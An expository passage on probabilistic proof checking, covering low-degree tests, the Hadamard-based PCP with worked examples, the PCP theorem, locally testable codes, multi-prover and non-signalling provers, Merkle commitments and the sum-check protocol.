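The proof extends the voting argument for linear functions. Let ρ be the test's rejection probability, and let g(x) be the most common value that the correction formula returns at x over all choices of h. As before, f and g differ on at most a 2ρ fraction of inputs. In the linear case, two votes agreed whenever two runs of the test accepted. Here the votes from directions h and k agree if the test accepts on 2(d + 1) lines in the grid of points x + ih + jk. Of these lines, d + 1 run in direction k from x + h, x + 2h, ..., x + (d + 1)h, and the other d + 1 run in direction h from x + k, x + 2k,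 ..., x + (d + 1)k. Expanding either vote along these lines gives the same weighted sum over the grid. Since each line is uniformly random, the two votes agree with probability at least 1 − 2(d + 1)ρ.

A second grid shows that g satisfies the test's equation on every line if (2d + 5)(d + 1)ρ is below 1. Over a field of more than 2d elements, any function that satisfies the equation on every line is a polynomial of degree at most d. The guarantee weakens as the degree grows because a larger d requires a smaller ρ.

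### The cost of higher degree

A higher degree adds queries to each run and, under Goldreich's bound, also requires more runs. *Some Improvements to Total Degree Tests* (Friedl and Sudan, 2013), a corrected version of a 1995 paper, largely removed the need for extra runs. In the variant that Goldreich describes, the verifier queries d + 1 evenly spaced points on a random line and one more point chosen at random from the whole line. If the field size is a large enough multiple of d, this test rejects with probability at least δ/2 or 0.124, whichever is smaller. The table shows the queries needed to reject a function at distance 10% with 99% confidence.

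| Degree | Queries per run | Total, evenly spaced points | Total, last point random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 270 | 270 |
| 3 | 5 | 1,140 | 450 |
| 10 | 12 | 15,888 | 1,080 |
| 20 | 22 | 98,032 | 1,980 |

The verifier can make just two queries per run if the prover supplies a second table that lists, for every line, the d + 1 coefficients of f's polynomial on that line. The verifier picks a random line and a random point on it, reads one entry from each table and checks that they agree at that point. Each answer from the second table is d + 1 field elements long, so the verifier still reads more as the degree grows. *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026) starts from this version and encodes the long answers so that the verifier reads only a constant number of bits.

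Tests along lines remain informative even when they rarely accept. According to Goldreich, if a suitable test accepts f with probability at least 1%, then some polynomial of degree d agrees with f on at least 0.66% of inputs. Early results of this kind required a field much larger than d. *An Improved Line-Point Low-Degree Test* (2023) lowers this requirement to a field size proportional to d.

However, the field cannot be too small. Correction requires at least d + 1 non-zero values of t, and the Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives no useful bound once d reaches |F|. Checks along lines can also miss a high degree. In the field with four elements, for example, 1 + 1 = 0 and t⁴ = t for every t. The polynomial x²y² has degree 4, but on any line it becomes a combination of 1, t² and t⁴, which has degree at most 2 because t⁴ = t. It therefore passes every check for degree 2. Friedl and Sudan use this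 kind of example to show that their condition on the field size is the best possible. For prime fields, d + 2 elements suffice.

Testing is possible over smaller fields, but it takes many queries. Goldreich cites a test by Alon and colleagues for polynomials of degree d over the two-element field. It makes 2^(d+1) queries, which is about two million for degree 20, and Goldreich notes that the number of queries over this field must grow exponentially with the degree.

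### When answers are rounded

When a program computes with real numbers, interpolation magnifies its rounding errors. If each answer is off by at most α, the correction formula can be off by (2^(d+1) − 1) · α, which is 15α for degree 3 and about two million α for degree 20. As in the linear case, the corrector takes the median of the votes, which is within a given distance of the right value if more than half of the votes are.

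An approximate test therefore uses two error limits, α and a larger β. In *Low Degree Testing over the Reals*, Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2022) require the test to accept f if some polynomial of degree d is within α of f at every input. The test must usually reject f if every such polynomial differs from f by more than β on more than a fraction ε of inputs. In other cases, it may give either answer.

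Random shifts also need a new treatment over the real numbers, which have no uniform distribution. In a finite field, x + h is uniformly random for every x if h is. Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues instead draw h from a normal distribution and correct f only in a small ball around the origin, where adding x barely changes that distribution. They then extrapolate from the ball to the inputs the user cares about. This works for any distribution of inputs the user can sample from, as long as most inputs lie within a known distance of the origin. They must also assume that f is bounded near the origin, because some functions satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all real numbers but are unbounded on every interval.

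The number of queries is on the order of d⁵ + (d²/ε) · log(1/ε), regardless of the number of variables n. Arora, Kelman and Meir later removed the logarithmic factor. Polynomials require much more precision than additive functions, for which on the order of log n bits are enough. Extrapolation magnifies errors so much that β must exceed α by a factor whose number of digits grows like a power of n, with an exponent proportional to d. For a fixed degree, the program must therefore return a number of correct digits that is polynomial in n.

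A fixed error limit is often unsuitable. Kiwi, Magniez and Santha observe in *Approximate Testing with Error Relative to Input Size* that a small limit rejects good programs whose rounding errors grow with the input, while a large one accepts programs that make serious errors on small inputs. They let the limit grow with the input x, for example in proportion to |x|^p for some p below 1.

Their theorem for linear functions on the integers shows how much precision such a test loses. Suppose the limit is constant and the additive equation is off by more than this limit for at most 0.1% of pairs. Then some linear function is within 34 times the limit of the program's answers on all but 6.4% of inputs in a range a quarter as wide as the one tested. If the limit grows like the square root of the input, the factor rises from 34 to about 70. In that case, the bound on the share of exceptional inputs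 is proportional to the square root of the violation rate, so halving the bound requires a violation rate one quarter as high. Kiwi and colleagues show that this square-root dependence is unavoidable without further assumptions about the limit, and they prove a similar result for polynomials in one variable.

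## A written proof checked with a constant number of queries

The linearity test and self-correction let a verifier check a written proof by reading only twelve of its bits. The prover writes the whole proof before the verifier tosses any coins, so the proof is an oracle. A written proof designed for a verifier that reads a few randomly chosen positions is a **probabilistically checkable proof**, or PCP.

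A verifier cannot reliably check an ordinary proof with a constant number of queries. Suppose a prover claims that a million equations have a common solution and writes down the values of the unknowns. If these values violate only one equation, a verifier that picks an equation at random and reads the values in it will miss the violation 999,999 times out of a million. The prover must therefore rewrite the solution so that even one violation makes a large share of the possible checks fail.

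### Quadratic equations over two elements

The proof system below comes from *Proof verification and the hardness of approximation problems* by Arora, Lund and colleagues (1998). It handles systems of quadratic equations over the two-element field. Each equation sets a sum of products uᵢuⱼ equal to 0 or 1. A sum can also include single variables, because uᵢ = uᵢ · uᵢ for bits.

Such systems can express every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that a verifier can check quickly. The program that checks the certificate becomes a circuit of AND and NOT gates, with a variable for each input and each gate's output. An AND gate with inputs x and y and output z gives the equation z + xy = 0. A NOT gate with input x and output z gives z + x = 1. A last equation sets the circuit's final output to 1, so the system has a solution exactly when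 some certificate passes. Katz (2014), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, points out that if linear equations were enough, every problem in NP would have a fast algorithm, since linear systems are easy to solve.

### The two tables

Let u be a solution with n bits. The prover writes two tables.

- The **linear table** L has an entry for every n-bit string r. L(r) is the sum of the bits uᵢ at the positions where r has a 1.
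- The **product table** Q has an entry for every n × n matrix C of bits. Q(C) is the sum of the products uᵢuⱼ at the positions where C has a 1.

The **Hadamard code** encodes a string in this way, by listing all the linear combinations of its bits. L encodes the n bits of u, and Q encodes their n² pairwise products. In an honest proof, both tables are linear functions. The left side of any equation in the system is a sum of these products, so its value is a single entry of Q.

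### The four checks

The verifier makes four checks and accepts only if all of them pass.

1. **L is linear.** Run the linearity test once on L (3 queries).
2. **Q is linear.** Run the linearity test once on Q (3 queries).
3. **The tables agree.** Draw two n-bit strings r and s and an n × n matrix M. Let rsᵀ be the matrix with a 1 in row i and column j exactly when rᵢ = sⱼ = 1. Check that Q(rsᵀ + M) − Q(M) = L(r) · L(s) (4 queries).
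4. **The equations hold.** Toss a coin for each equation and add up those that come up heads. Let A be the coefficient matrix of this sum and b its right side. Draw a fresh matrix M and check that Q(A + M) − Q(M) = b (2 queries).

This makes twelve queries in total. Harsha and Cotter (2007), in *NP ⊆ PCP [poly, O(1)]*, count fourteen because their verifier reads from L the single-variable terms of the equations. Katz saves two queries by treating those terms as products, as we do here.

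An honest proof always passes. For the third check, L(r) · L(s) expands to the sum of all the products rᵢsⱼuᵢuⱼ, which is Q(rsᵀ).

Suppose first that both tables in a dishonest proof are exactly linear. Then L encodes some string u, and Q encodes some matrix W that should equal uuᵀ, the matrix of products uᵢuⱼ. The two sides of the third check differ by rᵀDs, where D = W − uuᵀ. If D is not zero, then by the argument behind Freivalds's check, Ds is non-zero for at least half of all s. For each such s, rᵀ(Ds) equals 1 for exactly half of all r. The check therefore detects that W ≠ uuᵀ with probability at least 1/4. The probability is exactly 1/4 if D has a single 1, and 3/8 if D has two 1s in different rows and columns.

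If the tables agree but u violates some equation, the fourth check detects this with probability exactly 1/2. Changing the coin toss for that equation changes whether the sum of the chosen equations holds, so the sum fails for half of all possible toss outcomes.

### Why some answers need correcting

In the third check, r and s are uniformly random, so the verifier can read L directly, and the chance that a read is wrong is the fraction of L's entries that are wrong. But the matrix rsᵀ is far from uniformly random. For n = 10, matrices of this form make up about one in 10^24 of all 10 × 10 matrices. A prover could make Q linear everywhere else and choose its values on these matrices to match L(r) · L(s). The linearity test would almost never query one of them, and a verifier that read Q(rsᵀ) directly would always accept.

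The verifier therefore recovers the value at rsᵀ from Q(rsᵀ + M) and Q(M). Each of these points is uniformly random, so the prover cannot concentrate errors on them. The prover could also concentrate errors on the possible values of A in the fourth check, because A is always one of at most 2^m sums of the m equations, which the prover knows in advance.

Katz also describes a proof with only one table. Since uᵢ = uᵢuᵢ, L(r) equals the entry of Q for the matrix with r on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the prover can leave out L. Diagonal matrices are not uniformly random either, so the verifier has to correct those values too. The agreement check then takes six queries instead of four, but the verifier no longer needs three queries to test L, so the total is eleven.

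### A three-variable example

Take the system

u₁u₂ + u₃ = 1

u₁u₃ + u₂ = 1

u₂u₃ + u₁ = 1,

which has the solution u = 101. An honest prover fills the linear table with L(r) = r₁ + r₃:

| r | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L(r) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The product table has 2⁹ = 512 entries, one for each 3 × 3 matrix C. The products u₁u₁, u₁u₃, u₃u₁ and u₃u₃ are 1 and the rest are 0, so Q(C) = C₁₁ + C₁₃ + C₃₁ + C₃₃.

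Suppose the verifier draws r = 110, s = 011 and the matrix M with rows 101, 010 and 110 for the agreement check. The matrix rsᵀ has rows 011, 011 and 000, so rsᵀ + M has rows 110, 001 and 110. The verifier reads Q(rsᵀ + M) = 0 and Q(M) = 1, whose difference is 1 modulo 2. It also reads L(110) = 1 and L(011) = 1, whose product is also 1, so the check passes.

Changing the right side of the second equation to 0 makes the system unsolvable. The second equation then gives u₂ = u₁u₃, and substituting this into the first gives u₁u₃ + u₃ = 1. This requires u₃ = 1 and u₁ = 0, so u₂ = 0, which violates the third equation.

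A dishonest prover could keep the two tables for 101. They pass the first three checks, but 101 violates the second equation, so the fourth check rejects them half the time.

The prover does better by treating the products as independent unknowns. It keeps L and changes only the value assigned to u₁u₃ from 1 to 0, leaving u₃u₁ at 1, which gives Q′(C) = C₁₁ + C₃₁ + C₃₃. This table is linear and satisfies all three equations, so it always passes the linearity and equation checks, and only the agreement check can catch it. With the same r, s and M as before, Q′(rsᵀ + M) and Q′(M) are both 0, so their difference is 0, while L(110) · L(011) is still 1. The verifier rejects whenever r₁ = s₃ = 1, which holds for 16 of the 64 pairs (r, s).

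The prover could also evade the agreement check by flipping Q′ at the 16 matrices rsᵀ that reveal the fault. A verifier that read Q′(rsᵀ) directly would then accept every pair r, s. The 16 flips put the table at distance 1/32 from linear, and the linearity test rejects it about 9% of the time. With ten variables, similar flips change 262,144 of about 10^30 entries, and the linearity test rejects the table with probability below 10^-24. Self-correction removes the advantage of these flips, and in the three-variable case the corrected agreement check rejects at least 23% of the time, nearly as often as before the flips.

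### The chance of accepting a false claim

In general, L and Q may be only close to linear. Suppose each is within distance δ of a linear function. The agreement check reads four entries, each at a uniformly random point, so at least one of them is wrong with probability at most 4δ. For the two entries in the equation check, the bound is 2δ. Every proof of a false claim has at least one of these faults:

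| Fault | Minimum rejection probability | With δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| L or Q is at distance δ or more from linear | δ | 5% |
| The nearest linear functions do not agree | 1/4 − 4δ | 5% |
| The string encoded by L violates an equation | 1/2 − 2δ | 40% |

The verifier therefore rejects a false claim at least 5% of the time. The value of δ appears only in the analysis, so a better choice improves the bound without changing the checks. With the sharper bound for the linearity test, 3δ − 6δ² for small distances, setting δ to about 3.7% gives a rejection probability of at least 10.2%. Repeating all four checks 130 times brings the soundness error below one in a million and takes 1,560 queries in total, regardless of the number of variables.

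A larger field makes some of the checks more reliable. *The PCP Theorem in Lean*, a plan for a machine-checked proof, gives an upper bound of (2p − 1)/p² on the probability that two exactly linear but disagreeing tables pass the agreement check over a field of p elements. The bound is 3/4 for p = 2 and about 2% for p = 101.

### The price in length

The two tables together have 2^n + 2^(n²) entries, which is 520 for three variables, about 10^30 for ten and about 10^120 for twenty. Nobody could write out a proof of the last size, but with twenty variables and twenty equations its verifier would toss 1,700 coins and read only twelve bits. An ordinary verifier would read the whole solution, which is twenty bits long.

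The number of coin tosses limits how long a PCP needs to be. A verifier that makes R tosses and q queries can reach at most q · 2^R positions, as Arora and Barak note in *Computational Complexity*, so the prover can leave out any others. With twelve queries and twenty tosses, that is about 12.6 million positions. A proof of length polynomial in n therefore corresponds to a verifier that tosses only O(log n) coins, while the Hadamard verifier tosses more than 4n².

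### The PCP theorem

The **PCP theorem**, proved in 1992, states that every problem in NP has proofs of polynomial length that a verifier can check with a constant number of queries. For a claim of length n, the verifier runs in polynomial time and tosses on the order of log n coins. A correct proof of a true claim always passes, and every proof of a false claim passes with probability at most 1/2. Arora and Barak say that the verifier can query as few as three bits, with some constant soundness error.

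The verifier saves effort only in reading the proof. It must still read the whole claim, such as the full list of equations, to determine which claim it is checking.

The theorem can also be stated in terms of constraints instead of a verifier. For each outcome of the coin tosses, the verifier applies a fixed rule to the few bits it reads, and this rule is a constraint on the bits of the proof. The probability that the verifier accepts is then the fraction of constraints that the proof satisfies. If the claim is true, some proof satisfies all of them, and if it is false, no proof satisfies more than half. An algorithm that reliably estimated the largest satisfiable fraction, even just accurately enough to distinguish these two cases, could therefore solve every problem in NP.

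Johan Håstad later proved precise limits of this kind. One concerns formulas whose clauses each join three different variables or their negations by "or". A random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, because only one of the eight settings of a clause's three variables violates it. Wu's *PCP (i)* gives Håstad's result that it is as hard as any problem in NP to distinguish a fully satisfiable formula from one where at most slightly more than 7/8 of the clauses can be satisfied at once.

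### Shortening the proof

Low-degree polynomials replace most of the Hadamard tables. For a solution of a million bits, Q would have 2^(10^12) entries. The low-degree extension in the earlier example also encodes a million entries, but its table has only about 10^18, the cube of a million. As n grows, the length stays polynomial in n with a degree and field size that grow only like powers of log n.

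The verifier must then use this extension to check the claim. Amireddy and colleagues do this for the problem of colouring a graph's vertices with three colours so that joined vertices differ, a problem as hard as any in NP. The prover extends the table of colours to a polynomial, from which the verifier can form two more. One is 0 wherever a vertex has a permitted colour, and the other is 0 wherever two joined vertices have different colours. The graph can be coloured this way exactly when some choice of colours makes both polynomials 0 at every point of the original grid.

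Checking the grid points one by one would take too many queries, so the prover supplies a certificate. Let H be the set of values that each coordinate takes on the grid, and let Zᵢ be the product of the factors xᵢ − h for all h in H. Every Zᵢ is 0 on the whole grid. A polynomial P is 0 on the grid exactly when

P = R₁Z₁ + … + RₘZₘ

for some polynomials Rᵢ of low degree. The prover writes down the Rᵢ, and the verifier checks this equation at one random point. If the field is large enough, this almost always exposes a false equation, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. Amireddy and colleagues pack all the Rᵢ into one polynomial with twice as many variables, so a constant number of queries is enough. Earlier proofs used the sum-check protocol for this step, which the next section describes.

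All these checks assume that the tables contain low-degree polynomials, and testing this assumption is the main obstacle. The two-query low-degree test makes few enough queries, but the answers from its table of lines are too long. The verifier may read only a constant number of bits, and the number of bits in each answer grows like a power of log n.

**Composition** solves this by having the prover add a second, inner proof for each possible set of answers. An inner verifier uses this proof to check that the outer verifier would accept those answers, without reading them in full. One round of composition with a polynomial-based verifier reduces what remains to be read to a power of log log n. The Hadamard proof is then short enough to use, since its tables for a string of that size have less than polynomial length in n.

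The inner proof must be about the answers that are actually in the outer table. Otherwise a prover could write a valid inner proof about other, acceptable answers. Harsha and Cotter add a check to the Hadamard verifier to prevent this. It reads a random bit of the answer string and compares it with the same bit of the encoded solution, which it recovers from L by self-correction. The check takes three more queries and guarantees only that the string is close to an acceptable one. The outer verifier must therefore be **robust**, meaning that the answers it reads from a false proof are usually far from any it would accept, not just wrong in one bit.

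Much of the difficulty in earlier algebraic proofs of the theorem comes from preparing verifiers for composition. Amireddy and colleagues avoid composition by encoding the long answers in a form that a verifier can test with few queries. They start with a polynomial in one variable, write each exponent in digits, and use a separate variable for each possible digit in each position. With exponents below 100 and decimal digits, x³⁷ becomes y₃z₇, where y₃ stands for x³⁰ and z₇ for x⁷. A polynomial with 100 coefficients becomes one of degree 2 in twenty variables, which the verifier can test and correct with a number of queries that depends only on the degree. To evaluate the original polynomial at x, the verifier substitutes the corresponding power of x for each variable. Using more digits gives fewer variables and a shorter table, but a higher, though still constant, degree. A Hadamard-type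 code then turns the field elements into bits. The instructions for the verifier and for the honest prover each fit on about a page, and Lee has formalised the proof in Lean.

In 2005, Irit Dinur found a different method, known as gap amplification. It starts from a system of constraints in which a false claim may violate only one constraint. Each round roughly doubles the fraction of violated constraints and increases the size of the system by a constant factor, so on the order of log n rounds make the fraction constant. Each round also uses inner proofs whose length is exponential in the size of the constraints they check, but those constraints have constant size, so the proofs do too. *Zero Knowledge for Free up to Linear Query Bounds* (2026) builds on this construction and corrects a step in the printed proof. The step relies on an inequality that fails if an assignment differs from every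 solution in more than half of its positions, as the all-ones string does when the only solution is all zeros. Replacing the distance with 1/2 in such cases fixes the proof.

### Locally testable codes

The Hadamard code and the low-degree polynomials are error-correcting codes. Such a code encodes each k-bit message as a longer N-bit codeword, so that any two distinct codewords differ in many positions. Its rate is k/N, and its relative distance is the smallest fraction of positions in which two distinct codewords differ. A code is **locally testable** if there is a verifier that makes a constant number of queries to a string, always accepts codewords, and rejects any other string with probability at least proportional to its distance from the nearest codeword.

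The Hadamard code has relative distance 1/2 and a three-query test, but its rate is only k/2^k, or about 1% for messages of ten bits. A randomly chosen code usually has a good rate and distance, but testing it takes a number of queries proportional to its length. Researchers defined locally testable codes in the 1990s with PCPs in mind, and for decades they did not know whether one code could have constant rate, constant distance and a constant number of queries. Dinur, Evra and colleagues constructed such codes explicitly in *Good Locally Testable Codes* (2022). *Locally Testable Codes with constant rate, distance, and locality* (2021) gives them for every rate below 1, so the codeword can be only slightly longer than the message. The distance and the number of queries depend on the chosen rate.

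These codes do not by themselves give equally short PCPs, because a PCP verifier must check not only that a string encodes some message but also that the message solves the problem. *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (2024) constructs proofs whose length is n times a power of log n, and it still uses a Hadamard-based proof for quadratic equations as a component.

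## Questioning a prover that can change its answers

The linearity test, self-correction and the twelve-query proof check all rely on the answers being fixed before the verifier asks its first question. A verifier that queries a company over a network can't be sure that they are.

### How an adaptive prover defeats the earlier checks

Suppose a user wants g(x) for a linear function g, and the prover knows x. The prover answers every query in the linearity test correctly, so it passes. During the correction, the user first queries r, and the prover returns g(r). The user then queries x + r, and the prover returns g(x + r) + 1. The difference is g(x) + 1 for every r, so every vote is for the same wrong value, and taking more votes doesn't help.

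For example, let g be x₁ + x₂ on three bits and let x be 100, where g is 1. If the user draws r = 010, the prover correctly answers 1. The next query is 110, where g is 0, but the prover answers 1, so the vote is 1 − 1 = 0. Asking in the opposite order doesn't help, because the two query points still add up to x.

A fixed table could cause the same error by storing any linear function h with h(x) = g(x) + 1, which passes the linearity test but gives the wrong value at x. But h differs from g on half of all inputs, so a user who knows g at a few random points would soon notice. The adaptive prover answers all such spot checks correctly.

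The proof check from the previous section fails just as badly if a prover answers queries one by one instead of writing the tables. For the three-variable system that has no solution, the prover answers 0 to each of the first eleven queries, which passes both linearity tests and the agreement check. The equation check reads Q(M) and then Q(A + M). The prover works out A from these two matrices, and from A it works out which equations the verifier added up and what the right side b should be. It answers b and passes every time.

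Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) state in *Delegating Computation* that a verifier using a PCP in practice must either hold the whole proof, even though it reads only a few bits, or have a guarantee that the prover cannot change the proof once the queries begin.

### A second prover kept apart

A verifier can get this guarantee by questioning two provers that cannot communicate. They may agree on a plan beforehand, but during the questioning each sees only its own queries. Researchers introduced such **multi-prover interactive proofs** around 1988, according to Kolli and Anand.

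Besides sending r to one prover and x + r to the other, the verifier must compare the provers with each other. Otherwise, one could answer with g and the other with g + 1, which would still shift every vote by one. A standard method turns any PCP into a two-prover proof as follows.

1. Send all the queries of the PCP verifier to prover A.
2. Pick one of these queries at random and send it to prover B.
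3. Accept if A's answers pass the PCP verifier's checks and B's answer matches A's.

Prover B sees only one query, so its answers form a fixed table. (If the provers share random bits, each outcome of those bits gives one such table.) When the claim is false, the PCP verifier would reject this table with some probability. When it would reject, prover A can pass only by answering at least one of the q queries differently from the table, and the comparison detects this with probability at least 1/q.

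The twelve-query check rejects a false claim at least 10.2% of the time, so its two-prover version rejects one at least 10.2%/12, or about 0.85%, of the time. Bringing the soundness error below one in a million takes about 1,620 runs, one after another, instead of 130.

A question of n bits can point to any of 2^n positions in a proof, so a polynomial-time verifier can check an exponentially long proof this way. The problems that have multi-prover proofs with a polynomial-time verifier are exactly those in NEXP, whose "yes" answers have certificates of up to exponential length that can be checked in exponential time.

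### A commitment to the whole table

With only one prover, cryptography can fix the answers in advance. *Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026) describes a **commitment scheme** as a two-stage protocol. The sender first chooses a value and sends a short string, the commitment. Later, the sender reveals the value with some extra data, and the receiver checks both against the commitment. The scheme is hiding if the commitment reveals nothing about the value, and binding if the sender cannot open it to two different values.

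Gozon and Tian illustrate this with the three-colouring problem from the previous section. The prover claims to know a valid colouring and commits to the colour of each vertex separately. The verifier then picks a random edge, and the prover opens the commitments at its two ends. If the graph has no valid colouring, at least one edge joins two vertices of the same colour. With 100 edges, the verifier therefore catches the prover with probability at least 1% in each round. After 10,000 rounds, the probability that the prover has escaped detection is below e^-100.

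Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol applies the same idea to a PCP, with one commitment for the entire proof. Its hash function turns data of any length into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. The prover hashes the entries of the proof in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one string remains. This structure is a **Merkle tree**, and the last string is its root.

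1. The prover writes the PCP, builds the tree and sends the root.
2. The verifier tosses its coins and sends the positions it wants to read.
3. The prover sends those entries, each with the neighbouring hashes on the path from the entry to the root.
4. The verifier recomputes the root from each entry, and runs the PCP verifier's checks if all the results match.

For a proof of about a million entries, the path has 20 steps. With 32-byte hashes, each opened entry takes 640 extra bytes. To open one position to two different values, the prover would need two different inputs with the same hash somewhere along the path.

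The prover has to write out the whole proof before hashing it. Even the polynomial-length proofs of the PCP theorem were long in practice, and Thaler notes in *Modern Verifiable Computation* that all the systems implemented by the time of his lecture avoided short PCPs.

A prover with unlimited computing power could find two inputs with the same hash, so Kilian's protocol is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Cryptographers call this computational soundness, and they call a protocol with only this guarantee an **argument** rather than a proof. The distinction matters in practice because the hardness assumptions are unproven. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent results found by AI that would give a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, though reviewers have not yet confirmed them. A verifier that runs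 the prover on its own machine can avoid such assumptions by rewinding the prover to an earlier state between queries, as a later section explains.

### Provers with correlated answers

The analysis of separated provers assumed that each answers from a table agreed in advance. Provers that share entangled quantum particles can correlate their answers in ways that no such agreement allows, without exchanging messages. *Three-player entangled XOR games are NP-hard to approximate* (2013) analyses a version of the linearity test for this case. The verifier sends x, y and x + y to three provers in random order. If the provers pass with probability 1 − ε, then a single measurement that does not depend on the question yields a linear function that predicts a prover's answer to a random question with an error on the order of √ε.

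Physicists also study a broader class of strategies, called **non-signalling**. *Toward Probabilistic Checking against Non-Signaling Strategies with Constant Locality* (Jahanara, Koroth and Shinkar, 2020) defines a k-non-signalling function as a collection of probability distributions over answers, one for each set of at most k queries. If two sets share queries, the answers to the shared queries must have the same distribution in both. An answer may therefore depend on the other queries, but no prover can learn anything about those queries from its own answers. The number k, called the locality, corresponds to the number of provers. The verifier must present all its queries at once and can use the function only once.

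A small example shows how this differs from a random choice of table. Consider these rules for queries on three-bit strings:

- The answer at 000 is always 0.
- For three different non-zero strings, one of the three answers, picked at random, is 0 and the other two are 1.
- For one or two non-zero strings, the answers have the distribution they would have as part of such a triple.

These rules are non-signalling with k = 3, and they pass the linearity test every time. When x and y are different and non-zero, exactly two of the three answers are 1, so they sum to 0. The other cases reduce to f(x) = f(x) or f(x) + f(x) = 0. Each non-zero string receives the answer 1 with probability 2/3. But a linear function on three bits is 1 at no more than four of the seven non-zero strings. A random choice among linear functions therefore gives 1 with probability at most 4/7, averaged over these strings,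 and cannot reproduce these answers.

Chiesa, Manohar and Shinkar (2018) proved in *Testing Linearity against Non-Signaling Strategies* that a non-signalling strategy that passes the test with high probability must be close to a quasi-distribution over linear functions. A quasi-distribution assigns each linear function a weight, and the weights add up to 1, but some may be negative. In the example, the weights are 1/6 for each of the seven non-zero linear functions and −1/6 for the zero function. At any non-zero string, four of the functions are 1, so the probability of the answer 1 is 4/6, as required. The weights also give the correct probabilities for every pair of queries. The proof of the general result extends Fourier analysis to such weights.

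The closeness holds for the self-corrected function. Each corrected value takes two queries, so correcting a function with locality k gives one with locality k/2, rounded down. If the original passes the test with probability 1 − ε, the corrected function is within 2^O(k) · ε of a linear one in this broader sense. As k grows, the rejection rate ε must shrink exponentially to keep the same guarantee.

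A proof that is sound against non-signalling provers can also be used with a single prover. The verifier encrypts each query under a separate key and sends them all to the prover, which computes the answers without decrypting the queries. The prover might correlate its answers, but it cannot make one answer reveal another query unless it breaks the encryption, so the proof remains sound. Kalai, Raz and Rothblum used this method in 2013 and 2014 to check any polynomial-time computation with one message in each direction. For a computation of T steps, the verifier's running time grows only as a power of log T.

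Their proof needs a locality that also grows like a power of log T. In *Probabilistic Checking against Non-Signaling Strategies from Linearity Testing*, Chiesa, Manohar and Shinkar show that the Hadamard-based PCP also works against non-signalling provers, with locality on the order of the squared logarithm of the problem's size. Whether a constant locality is enough remains open. Jahanara and colleagues prove that it is enough for a repeated version of this PCP with longer answers, assuming an unproven geometric hypothesis. *On Local Testability in the Non-Signaling Setting* (2020), by the same three authors, shows that the low-degree test works above a certain locality, but that below it some non-signalling functions always pass despite being far from any low-degree polynomial.

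### The sum-check protocol

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan found a protocol that needs neither a second prover nor cryptography. In the **sum-check protocol**, the prover claims that a polynomial g in v variables over a finite field sums to C over all assignments of 0 and 1 to its variables. The sum has 2^v terms, too many for the verifier to add up.

1. The prover sends a polynomial q₁(X) in one variable. An honest prover computes it by leaving the first variable of g open and summing over the 0/1 values of the others.
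2. The verifier checks that q₁ has no higher degree than g has in that variable, and that q₁(0) + q₁(1) = C.
3. The verifier draws a random field element r₁ and sends it to the prover. The claim is now that g, with its first variable set to r₁, sums to q₁(r₁) over the remaining variables.
4. The two parties treat the remaining variables in the same way, one per round, with a fresh random element each time.
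5. When no variables are left, the verifier computes g(r₁, …, r_v) and accepts if it equals q_v(r_v).

*Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) describes the sumcheck protocol as converting a claim about 2^v evaluations of g into a single evaluation at a random point. An honest prover always passes because each polynomial it sends gives exactly the sum that the next round starts from.

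Take g = x₁x₂ + x₃ over the integers modulo 101. Of the eight ways to set the variables to 0 or 1, x₁x₂ is 1 in two and x₃ is 1 in four, so the true sum is 6. An honest prover first sends 2X + 2, which equals 2 at X = 0 and 4 at X = 1.

Now suppose the prover claims 7. It cannot send 2X + 2, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 6 and the verifier would reject at once. It must send a different polynomial of degree at most 1, such as X + 3, whose values 3 and 4 add up to 7. The two lines cross only at X = 1. If the verifier draws r₁ = 1, both polynomials give 4, the claim for the next round is true, and the prover can finish honestly. If the verifier draws any other element, the prover must defend another false claim. One possible run looks like this.

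| Round | Correct polynomial | Prover sends | Equal only at | Verifier draws | Correct value | Claimed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2X + 2 | X + 3 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 10X + 1 | 4X + 2 | 17 | 3 | 31 | 14 |
| 3 | X + 15 | 2X + 6 | 9 | 20 | 35 | 46 |

Each polynomial passes the verifier's check on its values at 0 and 1. In round 2, for instance, 4X + 2 equals 2 at 0 and 6 at 1, which add up to the 8 claimed before. After round 3, the verifier computes g(5, 3, 20) = 15 + 20 = 35, which does not equal 46, so it rejects.

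The verifier can accept a false claim only if, in some round, the prover sends a wrong polynomial and the verifier draws a point where the wrong and correct polynomials agree. Two different polynomials of degree at most 1 agree at no more than one of the 101 field elements, so this happens in any round with probability at most 1/101. Over three rounds, the union bound gives a soundness error of at most 3/101, or about 3%.

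In general, the bound is vd/|F| for v variables, degree at most d in each, and a field of |F| elements. *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) refines it by following the claim from round to round. In the example, the prover is caught only if it is unlucky in all three rounds, so it escapes with probability 1 − (100/101)³, or 2.94%. A prover can reach this value by never sending a line parallel to the correct one.

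### Why adapting does not help

In a sum-check, the prover may choose each polynomial based on everything the verifier has sent so far. The soundness bound still holds because its proof treats each round separately and relies only on the next challenge being random and still unknown to the prover. Once the prover has sent the whole polynomial, the verifier can evaluate it at any point, so the prover cannot change its value after seeing the challenge.

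The order of the messages is essential. If the prover knew in advance that r₁ would be 5, it could send 58X + 25. This polynomial has the values 25 and 83 at 0 and 1, which add up to 108 = 7, and the correct value 12 at 5. The prover could then answer honestly for the rest of the run, and the verifier would always accept the false claim.

*Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a machine-checked proof of the soundness bound by induction on the number of variables. It models the prover as an arbitrary function that has a memory and receives the latest challenge in each round. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) uses this theorem and also describes the prover as a function from the challenges so far to the next polynomial. The two descriptions are equivalent, since a prover with a memory can store all the challenges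 it has received.

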